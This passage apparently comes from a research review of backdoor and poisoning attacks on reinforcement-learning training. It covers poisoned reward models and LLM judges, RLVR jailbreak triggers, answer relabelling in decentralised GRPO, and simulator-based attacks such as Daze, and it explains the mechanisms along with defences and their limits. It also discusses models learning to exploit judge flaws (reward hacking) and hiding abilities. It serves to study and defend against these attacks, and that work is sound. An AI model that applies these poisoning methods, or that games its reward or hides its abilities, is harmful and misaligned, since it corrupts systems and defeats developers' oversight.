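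Longer reasoning alone did not protect the small model that Guo and colleagues tested, even though a model that reasons at length before answering might notice that the trigger makes no sense and ignore it. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the attack success rate rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after maths training. The rate was 83% for answers with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning and 87% for those with more than 1,500. Guo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, but a four-point difference is small, and the requests that prompted long reasoning may have been easier to exploit.

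The attacker's advantage over someone with no access to training is less clear. Guo and colleagues also tried published jailbreak methods on the untouched Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a request until it works, succeeded on 56% of requests on average, and PAP, which uses human persuasion techniques, succeeded on 74%. The poisoned model with the trigger reached 65%. Planting a backdoor in a model this easy to jailbreak takes a lot of effort for a similar result, although combining the trigger with PAP raised the average to 86%. The backdoor would be much more useful in a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks, but such a model would probably also give fewer harmful answers during training, and nobody has yet reported whether the attack can still get started there.

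### Comparison with other training methods

Guo and colleagues planted backdoors using supervised training on example answers, RLHF and RLVR. Supervised training was the most efficient, matching with about 50 poisoned examples what RLVR achieved with 200. RLHF did worst, even though the attacker had poisoned both the reward model and the prompts. The trigger in the RLHF attack was a single made-up word, which wouldn't by itself make a model give harmful answers, so PPO probably had few of them to reinforce.

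The RLVR backdoor did less damage to the model's other abilities than the supervised one and was harder to remove. With 200 poisoned examples, supervised training lowered average performance on general benchmarks from 45.6 to 42.7, while RLVR left it at 45.5. The researchers tested two backdoor defences on both models. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens that the suspect model rates as far more likely than the second model does. CROW briefly retrains the model on clean examples, with slight disturbances to the input, so that its internal layers stay consistent with each other. CleanGen cut the supervised backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and CROW cut it to 23.5%, but the RLVR backdoor's rate was still 57% after CleanGen and 61% after CROW.

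Guo and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think changes the model's decisions more deeply than supervised training does. The experiment can't establish that, because the triggers differed too. The supervised backdoor used the same made-up word as RLHF, and both defences seem better suited to a short, strange trigger than to a page of plausible instructions. CleanGen's second model, for instance, also receives those instructions and may assign the harmful continuation a high probability too. The supervised training also used a learning rate 200 times higher, which may explain some of the lost ability, though it applied only to a small set of added weights. Supervised training with the long trigger would show how much of the difference is due to the training method.

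The long trigger is also the attack's main weakness. Guo and colleagues concede that it is easier to detect than a short one, even in disguise, and that the method so far produces only universal jailbreaks. They tested only defences that act on the finished model or its inputs, and none that screen the training data. An ordinary content filter might well find most of the 200 poisoned prompts, because harmful requests stand out in a maths dataset. Developers who record the rollouts as well as the scores could also notice the model writing more and more harmful text during maths training.

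## What can an attacker do with a compromised reward model, judge or checker?

An attacker who supplies the reward model, judge or checker can decide the scores, much as TrojDRL's attacker replaced the game's reward with +1 or −1. In Guo and colleagues' attack, by contrast, the checker scored every answer correctly. Researchers have planted a working backdoor by controlling the scores in a small language model that chose between two answers. For the larger language models that now serve as judges, they have shown separately that poisoned data corrupts the verdicts and that a model in training learns to exploit a planted flaw. None of the studies below combines the two to produce a backdoor with a trigger.

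### A reward model with a hidden trigger

In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered a user who downloads a reward model and the reinforcement learning code from an attacker. They trained the reward model on film reviews, with a trigger word in 10% of the data, and used it to train GPT-2 to label reviews as positive or negative. The trigger made GPT-2 call a negative review positive. The attack success rate was 97.2% for the reward model and 98.4% for GPT-2. Without the trigger, GPT-2's accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 93.8% for a cleanly trained version.

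Shi and colleagues' backdoor passed from the reward model to the language model almost intact, whereas Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to change the language model as to corrupt the reward model. The film-review task was probably easier because it had only two answers, so GPT-2 would often give the target answer by chance and earn the false reward. Shi and colleagues' attacker also put the trigger into the training prompts, which someone who only supplies a reward model can't do.

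The effect of an attack also depends on whether the trigger is in the prompt or the answer. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes reward models backdoored by altering 1% of the training samples. Each altered sample has the trigger in one answer and a label marking that answer as the one humans preferred. A language model trained on such scores would learn to put the trigger in all its answers, which is a general bias rather than a backdoor.

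The false reward has to depend on both the trigger and the answer. If the reward model gives every answer to a triggered prompt a 5, the language model learns nothing from that prompt, for the same reason that TrojDRL failed on Breakout with only the +1. A reward model could instead give 5 to repairs with a security hole and 1 to all others when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model also depends on both, because it reverses its ranking of answers when the prompt contains the trigger.

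### A platform that swaps labels on chosen subjects

An attacker who runs the training software can look at the customer's data before deciding what to change. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) added a classifier to an RLHF platform to search the customer's preference data for a subject the attacker cares about. If the classifier finds nothing, the platform works normally, so a customer who tests it on unrelated data would see no problem. If it finds matches, the platform swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them, then trains the reward model and the language model as usual.

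In Entezami and Naseh's experiment, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech. They trained DistilBERT, a small network, to recognise hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, and it reached 93% accuracy. They used 6,192 of Anthropic's comparisons, a quarter of which DistilBERT had flagged. They then swapped the labels on different shares of the flagged pairs and trained two small reward models on each version. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs.

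| Reward model | No swaps | 25% of flagged pairs | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 65.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

Swapping every flagged label alters about 1,550 comparisons, or 25% of the data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr's labeller needed. If a quarter of the test pairs also contained hate speech, reversing the rankings on those pairs alone would lower DistilBERT's accuracy to about 58%. The observed 59.1% is therefore consistent with DistilBERT reversing almost all of its rankings on hate speech. GPT-2's accuracy fell by only half as much, so it may have learned the false preference less well.

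Entezami and Naseh then used PPO to train three GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with a clean reward model. Training with a poisoned reward model generally lowered these scores, most consistently when the platform had swapped all the flagged labels. The pattern varied between models, and the largest model's scores moved towards zero. The evidence is modest because the clean reward model ranked only about two-thirds of the test pairs correctly, and Entezami and Naseh did not measure how much hate speech the trained models wrote.

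They also point out that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores overall to a collection of texts related to hate speech. This is even weaker evidence, because a reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its rankings.

The attack has no trigger, so the language model gets worse on the chosen subject for every user. But a platform with this much access could also add a trigger to the flagged prompts before swapping the labels, which would reproduce Rando and Tramèr's attack without a dishonest labeller.

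### A judge trained on poisoned data

Where no rule can check an answer, developers often use a language model as the judge. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to score answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of its training examples. They also trained a second model, the attacker's, to put the trigger in every answer. For three levels of access to the judge's training data, the table shows the average score of the attacker's model before and after the judge was poisoned, and how often it got a 5 afterwards.

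| What the attacker can do | Rare word as trigger | Share of 5s | Writing style as trigger | Share of 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the trigger to examples that already score 5 | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.3% | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% |
| Add it to random examples and change their scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25.0% | 2.38 → 4.62 | 85.0% |
| Choose the examples as well | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% | 1.77 → 4.00 | 62.5% |

An attacker with full access picks examples that scored below 5 and changes their scores to 5, so that only the trigger can explain the high score. Poisoning 1% of the data this way raised the judge's average score from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave a 5 in 81% of cases. More access usually helped the attacker, but the writing-style trigger worked better with random examples than with chosen ones. Each result comes from answers to only 80 prompts, so some of these differences may be noise.

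The judge's owner might not notice the poisoning. On answers without the trigger, the judge agreed exactly with GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time before the attack and 45.0% after the full-access attack with a rare word as the trigger.

Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data of a toxicity judge, which decides whether a prompt is safe. According to the abstract, the poisoned judge passed toxic prompts 89% of the time, but the detailed results give 82.9%. It passed 45.0% before poisoning, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. The effect was much larger on a model that ranks documents for a search system. It put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean document.

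The best defence Tong and colleagues found was *model merging*, which averages the weights of two models that share a starting point. They merged the scoring judge with another judge trained to pick the better of two answers. Both judges had backdoors, yet merging cut the share of 5s from 93.8% to 0% and the average score from 4.9 to 1.6. Further training on clean data reduced the share to 6.3%, and adding worked examples to the judge's prompt reduced it only to 75%. The researchers think averaging dilutes the weight changes that make the trigger work.

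Merging also takes little compute and suits developers who want one judge for both kinds of task. But these results are for a rare-word trigger, and merging was much less effective against Dutta and colleagues' angry-language trigger.

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong and colleagues measured a judge's verdicts but did not train a language model on them. The attacker's model already had the trigger, whereas a model in training would have to come across the behaviour that earns the false score.

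### Does a model in training learn the flaw?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge and used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its scores. The judge consisted of two copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One scored each answer against a list of criteria, and the other added a bonus of 0.5 to the score if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise of itself and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each one on instruction following and medical questions.

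In six of the eight runs, the model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two runs were too rare in the model's answers for it to discover the bonus in time. The model began to exploit features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, such as the particular words, within about 120 steps. It took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting self-praise, probably because self-praise was at first more common in poor answers, so rewarding good answers discouraged it. A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation but had almost no effect on how quickly the behaviour then spread.

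A bonus for self-praise on medical questions lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas clean training raised it to 47.4.

These experiments close part of the gap that *BADJUDGE* leaves by showing that a small model will often learn to exploit a flaw planted in a much larger judge. But the bonus applied to every prompt. A backdoor would need the bonus to apply only to triggered prompts, which would give the model far fewer chances to discover it.

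An attacker might improve those chances by describing the flaw in the model's earlier training data. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment where the reward favoured positive-sounding answers but included a much larger, hidden bonus for answering in German. A control model never discovered the bonus, but a model whose earlier training included documents about a German-speaking chatbot answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and earned almost ten times the reward. It then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so the behaviour was hard to confine to the intended condition.

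A planted flaw can also persist when training occasionally uses a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues alternated a correct checker with a faulty one that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase did not interfere with solving the problem, using the correct checker on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy, but the model usually kept using the phrase. A target action that leaves the rest of the answer intact, such as loading an extra library in a working code fix, might persist too.

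### Leaving an accidental flaw in place

Wang and colleagues treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking raises the bias part while true quality stalls or falls. In *reward poisoning*, an attacker deliberately changes what the score rewards. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it responds to both in the same way. An accidental flaw often affects ordinary prompts and may ruin training in a way the developer notices, but an attacker can restrict a planted flaw to prompts with a trigger.

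Checkers often have accidental flaws. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of the checkers used in training with verifiable rewards. On one maths benchmark, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In 28.5% of tasks sampled from a program-repair benchmark, an attacker who could keep trying got a patch known to be wrong past the software tests.

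Some judges accept answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that punctuation-only answers fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that hide instructions in an answer to make the judge select it. Neither method requires access to the judge's training.

How often the reward is wrong matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the errors. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards for a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final maths accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But when Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any answer containing the name of a programming language, the model learned to write a program and make up its output, and its accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

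A similar failure happened by accident at Meta. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone on which agents handle email, calendars and shopping. A checker compares each agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact matching for details such as email identifiers and a language-model judge for free text. When the researchers used this checker as the reward in training, an agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code-like text. This overwhelmed the judge, which passed messages that contained no answer.

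The problem arose in search tasks, where the checker scored only the final message. Adding a general check on writing style stopped the problem. The checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, but those attempts came from ordinary runs of various models, so they don't show how well the checker would withstand another model trained against it.

Fixing one flaw in a judge may leave others. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining judges on the meaningless tokens that had fooled them. This prevented all eight training collapses caused by the false acceptances, but a new search found tokens that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

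A supplier who finds such a flaw could therefore do harm by not reporting it. The buyer would struggle to prove intent, because honest suppliers ship faulty checkers too. But the supplier gets only the behaviour that the flaw rewards. In another study in the review, leaky software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points and barely changed accuracy on new problems. Models tend to learn to exploit a flaw when that earns the reward more easily than doing the task. If the calendar program's tests only allow a particular library, repairs with and without it earn the same score, so training does not favour the library. An attacker who wants that library used would still have to plant a reward for it.

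## What does control over the model's recorded answers add?

An attacker who can write the model's recorded actions can insert the target action directly, instead of waiting for the model to do something worth rewarding, as an attacker who only sets the scores must. In games, this also gets around limits on the size of a false reward. In language-model training, Blagoev and colleagues used this kind of access to make honest models add a chosen phrase to nearly every answer within 40 training steps, without changing any scores.

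### When a false reward can't be large enough

Every environment has a smallest and a largest possible reward, and many training programs cut off or rescale anything outside a narrow range. Rathbun and colleagues point out in their Q-Incept paper that earlier attacks ignored these limits. On the Atari game Q\*bert, where real rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. The owner can catch these with a simple detector that flags any reward outside the environment's possible range, and therefore never flags a real one.

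An attacker who keeps rewards within the range may be unable to make the target action worthwhile. In the paper's example, an agent has two actions in its starting state. The ordinary action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Its return is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. The target action ends the episode with no reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the most the attacker can do is give the target action a reward of 1 and the ordinary action a reward of 0. The target action then has a return of 1, while the ordinary action still has a return of 9 because its rewards come later. The ordinary action has the higher return whenever γ is above one half.

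Forcing the agent to take the target action leaves that action's value at 1, but relabelling the recorded action raises it. The attacker waits until the agent has taken the ordinary action and done well, then adds the trigger to the stored observation, changes the stored action to the target action and sets its reward to 1. In the record, the target action earned 1 and then led to the good state, so it appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for the ordinary action.

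Q-Incept chooses which steps to poison by training a second network on the agent's untampered experience to estimate how good each action was. It mostly poisons steps with extreme estimates. If the action was good, the attacker replaces it with the target action and records the highest reward seen so far. If the action was bad, the attacker usually keeps it and records the lowest reward, so the agent learns not to ignore the trigger. In most environments, the attacker changed the action in about half of the poisoned steps.

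Rathbun and colleagues compared three attacks in seven environments and kept every false reward within the range of real rewards seen so far. The table shows attack success rates, and the poisoning rate is the percentage of time steps that were poisoned.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
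| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Simulated robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Defence of a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SleeperNets' earlier perfect results therefore depended on unlimited rewards. All three attacks still work on Breakout, probably because the target action there is to stand still, which does little harm if done briefly. The target action in Frogger is to move down, which can end the game immediately. On the network-defence task, Q-Incept's success rate stayed below 5% when the researchers left out the relabelling, so the choice of steps and the false rewards had little effect without it.

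The highway merge is hard partly because its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. Training is also short, which leaves the attacker's second network little time to learn. When the researchers gave the attacker a network that had already finished training on the task, the success rate rose to 93.4%. Write access to actions is therefore more useful to an attacker who knows the victim's task.

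The range detector can't catch Q-Incept, but an owner might notice slower training. The second network slowed training on Q\*bert to 730 steps per second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets. An owner could also keep a separate log of the actions the game received and compare it with the stored actions. Any mismatch would expose the relabelling, unless the attacker could edit both records.

### Answers from other people's machines

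Training with verifiable rewards usually has a narrow reward range because the scoring rule returns only 0 or 1. In decentralised GRPO, machines with different owners write the answers, but a malicious machine can't change the rewards. Sanderson and colleagues mention attacks by such machines but exclude them from their claim that GRPO is robust.

Machines in such a project exchange only text, which is far smaller than model weights, so the arrangement suits computers scattered across the internet. In the *horizontal* version, all machines answer the same prompts and pool their answers. In the *vertical* version, each machine picks its own prompts and supplies all the answers to each one.

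Suppose four machines in a horizontal run each submit three answers per prompt, and one machine is malicious. Its three answers solve the problem correctly but open with an irrelevant phrase. If the nine honest answers are all wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of +1.73. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so training reinforces the phrase along with the mathematics. If six of the nine honest answers are right, the advantage falls to +0.58, so the attack works best early in training, when fewer honest answers are right.

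The phrase becomes more likely even when honest answers earn the same advantage. For a single token, the push on the model's raw score is the advantage multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a 1% chance therefore gets about ten times the push of one with a 90% chance. Normally this larger push is offset because a rare token seldom appears in the samples, but the malicious machine supplies it every time.

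Blagoev and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted content on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The models solved school maths problems in words or, for the code attack, maths problems in Python. One machine in four was malicious, and each experiment ran for 100 steps with five random seeds. The last two columns cover defences explained below.

| Content of the poisoned answers | Version | Effect on honest models' answers | Token check | Judge |
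|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase before the reasoning | Horizontal | Phrase in almost 100% by step 40 | Stops it | Stops it |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Vertical | More than twice as long | Fails | Fails |
| Two and two make five | Vertical | False sum in about 90% | Fails | Works after about step 50 |
| Use of an attacker's code library | Horizontal | Library in just over 50% | Stops it | Stops it |

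The code attack did worst partly because the library offered only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which many programs did not need. The attack also noticeably lowered the honest models' reward during training, so a developer might have seen that something was wrong. Most of the attacks took longer to work on models with 3 billion parameters, as expected from the advantage calculation, since these models solve more problems on their own.

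If a fraction x of the group is poisoned and every honest answer fails, the total push from the poisoned answers is proportional to √(x(1 − x)). The push is greatest when half the group is poisoned, and it is still 80% of that maximum when one fifth is. In the vertical version, the attacker can reach the maximum by filling half the group with poisoned answers and the other half with gibberish that scores 0. As the share of malicious machines was reduced in experiments, the horizontal phrase attack eventually failed, but the vertical attack with the false sum hardly weakened.

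Withholding the answer key from the machines didn't protect the honest models. The attacker generated several solutions to each problem, treated the most common result as correct, and built the poisoned answer around it. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model also gave little protection, and it slowed the honest models' learning.

None of the four attacks has a separate trigger, so most of them produce a general bias. The false sum comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only in problems that involve that sum. A malicious machine could presumably plant a real backdoor by poisoning its answers only when a prompt has a chosen feature, but Blagoev and colleagues didn't test this.

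### Checking answers before learning from them

The first defence in the table, the token check, can be used when all machines hold the same model. Each machine runs every incoming answer through its own copy and rejects the answer if any token is outside the 50 most likely at that point. Checking an answer this way takes much less computation than generating one. But the long answers pass because they come from the model itself, and "5" apparently passes because it is among the 50 most likely tokens even after "2 + 2 =".

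The check also tests each token separately, so it can accept sequences that the model would almost never write. A token with a probability of 0.1% can easily be among the top 50. Five such tokens in a row would pass, although the model would write that sequence only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. In a stricter version, each machine would publish its random seed so that others could reproduce its answers exactly. This should stop every invented answer, but it requires software that gives identical results on different hardware. Blagoev and colleagues did not implement this stricter version.

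The second defence works even when the machines hold different models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judges each answer, and the reward becomes 0 if it finds anything false or irrelevant. In a separate test, the judge accepted 3.75% of answers with the planted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum. When it had to give a verdict without first writing out its criticisms, those rates rose to 86% and 19%.

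The careful judge also rejected a quarter of the correct solutions that came with the maths dataset, so the defence discards useful training data. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the correct solutions but also 37% of those with the phrase, perhaps because it assessed mainly the mathematics. The model being trained failed as its own judge. It was rewarded for accepted answers but not for judging well, and it soon accepted everything. The experiments did not test answers written to manipulate the judge, which attackers might also use.

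### Models that imitate their records

The effect of a false reward depends on the training method. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to control simulated robots from stored episodes. The best known, Decision Transformer, learns to predict the recorded action from recent observations, recent actions and the total reward still to come. When a user then asks for a high total, the model produces the kind of action that went with high totals in the records.

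The researchers trained such models on records that paired a trigger with a target action and a false reward. Varying the false reward had little effect on the attack success rate or normal performance in any of the three model types they tried. These models learn by copying the recorded action, and the reward is only another input. An attacker targeting them therefore needs write access to actions and gains almost nothing from also having write access to rewards.

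Dai and colleagues' attack, TrojanTO, alters a finished model by training it a little further on ten episodes, about 0.3% of an average dataset in their tests. It succeeded 71.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for Baffle, an earlier attack that poisons 10% of the episodes before training. The comparison favours TrojanTO because its attacker can edit the weights and fit the trigger to the model. Of the defences the researchers tried, only further training on clean episodes worked well.

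For language models, the closest equivalent is supervised training on saved answers, which also teaches the model to copy whatever was recorded. Rewards can still matter if a developer uses them to choose which answers to copy. In *Best-of-Venom*, poisoned reward models influenced a language model in this way, although it learned only from the selected answers.

### Tampering with the software that stores the record

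An attacker can edit training records without breaking into the machine if its owner installs the attacker's code. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) placed a backdoor in the rollout buffer, the software component that holds recorded episodes until the algorithm learns from them. Developers usually download such components and seldom inspect them. The attack, TrojanentRL, alters observations and rewards as they pass through the buffer. Vyas and colleagues also list actions among the data it changes when they compare attacks, but they write in the method description that it doesn't alter actions directly.

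Retraining normally removes a backdoor that exists only in a model's weights. With TrojanentRL, an owner who trains a new model from scratch, even with a different design, will train the backdoor into it too if they reuse the same buffer. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats every defence based on retraining, but this depends on their assumption that the defender reuses the compromised code. Retraining with a clean copy of that code would keep the backdoor out of the new model.

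The attack success rate was 97% to 100% on three Atari games but only 23% to 31% on the other three. TrojDRL did about equally well in the same tests. TrojDRL's 27% on Breakout is far below the 99.3% in Rathbun and colleagues' tests of Q-Incept, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two attacks than for judging how dangerous either is.

Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as needing much less access than earlier attacks. The attacker does need less access to get the malicious component into the system, but once it is running, the component can read and write the stored data much as an intruder could. A language-model developer who downloads code for storing rollouts would face the same risk, though the paper tests the attack only in games.

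The paper's second attack, InfrectroRL, edits a trained agent's weights without interfering with its training. The edits make a chain of neurons, one in each layer, respond to the trigger and push the agent towards the target action. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on all six games. It also got past two defences that had restored normal play in agents backdoored by TrojDRL. On Breakout, one of these defences brought the TrojDRL agent back to an average score of 330, but the InfrectroRL agent scored only 5.

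### Why supplied answers may matter more for language models

Results from separate experiments suggest that action access is more valuable to an attacker in language-model training than in games, but no study has compared the two directly.

Control over the recorded answers matters mainly because a language model, unlike an Atari agent, may never produce the target action by chance. Blagoev and colleagues' training runs used 384 answers per step, or 38,400 in 100 steps. If a model would use the planted phrase in one answer out of a million, the phrase would probably not appear even once in an honest run, so a corrupted checker would have no chance to reward it. An attacker who controls one of four machines can submit up to 96 answers containing the phrase at each step.

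Attackers who cannot control the recorded answers must get the model to produce the behaviour they want itself. Guo and colleagues needed long triggers and carefully screened prompts to make the model give harmful answers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines the same obstacle for developers trying to bring out an ability that other training has taught a model to hide. Reinforcement learning can bring the ability out only if the model shows it in its own attempts, whereas supervised training on another model's solutions provides the right behaviour directly. An outside machine in decentralised GRPO can partly do the same within reinforcement learning by supplying answers for the model to train on.

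The contrast is between small and large sets of possible actions, so robots that choose among continuous torques are in the same group as language models. Relabelling can also be decisive when the target action seems to lose too much later reward, as it did on the network-defence task. This second problem doesn't arise when a language model's episode is a single answer, because there are no later rewards to lose.

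An attacker's supplied answers must still earn a reward, so attaching a phrase to a correct solution is easier than replacing the solution with something harmful. Because Blagoev and colleagues used small models and mostly harmless content, their results don't show how quickly a model with thorough safety training would learn dangerous behaviour from other machines' answers.

In agentic training, the model may never try the harmful tool call, and if it does, the call may ruin the task and lose the final reward. An attacker who can write whole rollouts could get around both problems by inserting the call into the record of a successful attempt, much as Q-Incept inserts the target action into a successful game. A developer could look for this by rerunning the recorded tool calls in its own sandbox and checking that they produce the recorded replies.

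## Can a training environment or tool plant a backdoor without touching the reward?

A developer who writes its own tests controls the reward, but may still train on a simulator or tools that someone else built. In games and robotics, a malicious supplier can use this access to plant a backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated this with Daze, an attack in which the simulator neither reads nor changes the reward. Poisoned websites and tools have planted backdoors in language-model agents that learn by copying recorded sessions, but no published study seems to have tested whether tool replies can do the same during reinforcement learning.

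### How Daze uses an honest reward

Daze is a layer of code around an ordinary simulator. Most of the time, it passes on the agent's action and returns the true next state. At random moments, it adds the trigger to the observation. If the agent then picks the target action, Daze discards the action, shows the agent the same state without the trigger, and lets it choose again. If the agent picks anything else, Daze replaces its actions with random ones for several steps and disturbs its observations, for example with noise. In games with a fixed list of moves, this lasts eight steps. For robots, it lasts longer the further the agent's action was from the target.

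The customer's code scores what happens in the simulator, and random moves usually score badly, so the agent earns less when it ignores the trigger, even though the reward is unmodified. Suppose a robot at a junction has four possible actions, with returns of 10, 6, 4 and 0. The attacker wants it to choose the one worth 0, which is to drive straight into traffic. If the robot chooses that action when the trigger appears, nothing happens, and it can still earn 10, minus a little for the lost step. If it chooses anything else, Daze picks one of the four at random, for an average return of 5, and the random moves that follow can only lower this. The target action is therefore the best response to the trigger, and choosing it then never causes a crash during training. Once the robot is in use, no simulator intercepts the action, so the robot drives into traffic when it sees the trigger.

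Rathbun and colleagues prove that this works if acting at random is never part of an optimal policy for the task, and if the trigger and the disturbance produce observations that never occur otherwise. An optimal policy in the tampered simulator then always takes the target action when the trigger appears. It therefore avoids the random moves, so the rest of its task is the same as the original, and it must be optimal in the original task too.

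The assumption fails if, for example, two equally short routes lead to the destination, because choosing between them at random doesn't make the trip longer. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to work anyway, as long as the agent may later reach a state where random moves do harm. But real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee success in practice.

### Results in games and on robots

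Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on four Atari games, three simulated bodies from MuJoCo and two robot tasks of their own. The table gives attack success rates in simulation for agents trained with PPO. The last column compares the poisoned agent's normal return with a cleanly trained agent's.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Steps with random moves | Daze | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Return, Daze against clean |
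|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 100% | 88.2% | 104% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 100% | 95.7% | 126% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.6% | 94% |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 98% |
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 94% |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 111% |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | 0% | 65.5% | −5.1 against −5.4 |
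| Robot at a junction | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 95% |
| Robot waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 89% |

On the Atari games, Daze did about as well as attacks that control the reward. SleeperNets scored 100% on Frogger in these tests but 0% in the tests of Q-Incept, probably because its false rewards could again exceed the game's normal range here.

Daze's lead on the MuJoCo tasks is harder to interpret. TrojDRL and SleeperNets originally targeted agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both to continuous actions, so the two attacks' low scores may partly reflect the adaptation. The MuJoCo trigger was also an extra number in the observation, so nobody could show it to a real robot. At the junction, SleeperNets had the higher success rate but cut the normal return by a third, which an owner would notice.

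The length of Daze's punishment mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. On Hopper, with the trigger in 1% of steps, raising the punishment-length setting from 1 to 16 increased the attack success rate from 40% to 96%. Doubling the share of triggered steps to 2% then lowered the success rate to 86% and cut the normal return by about a third. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training algorithm. Daze succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against TD3, another algorithm for continuous control. Against the older DQN, it reached only 74% on Breakout at first, but putting the trigger in 1% of steps raised this to 90%.

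The researchers then transferred the two robot policies to real machines with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. A small wheeled robot normally waited at the junction for another robot to cross, but when the foam was in view, it accelerated and crashed into the other robot. A larger robot carrying a ball on a plate to a table also reacted to the foam. It spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos and speeds recorded in runs with and without the trigger. It shows that a backdoor from a simulator can work on hardware, but the researchers didn't measure how often.

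An owner who inspected the training data might mistake the attack for a common training technique. Robot developers often add noise to a simulator's images and actions so that the agent can cope with the real world, and Daze's disturbances look much the same. Checking the rewards would not reveal the attack, because they are genuine. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, although they concede that reading it may not expose the attack.

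### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB, an attack that requires even less access. The attacker supplies only an opponent for the victim to train against, and the opponent makes only legal moves. It contains one policy that plays to win, another that loses as quickly as possible, and a detector that infers the victim's moves from changes in the game.

The opponent normally plays to win. Now and then it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. If the victim then also does nothing for four steps, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has collected a set amount of genuine points, then plays to win again. The victim learns that standing still after the trigger leads to easy points. BACKDOORL also used a motionless opponent as its trigger, but its attacker had to train the victim's network.

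The researchers tested SCAB on three two-player Atari games, with two training algorithms and two kinds of network. According to the paper's abstract, corrupting 3% of the data gave a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by 80%. The 3% is the probability that the opponent starts the trigger, and each start affects several further steps, so the share of affected steps is probably higher than 3%.

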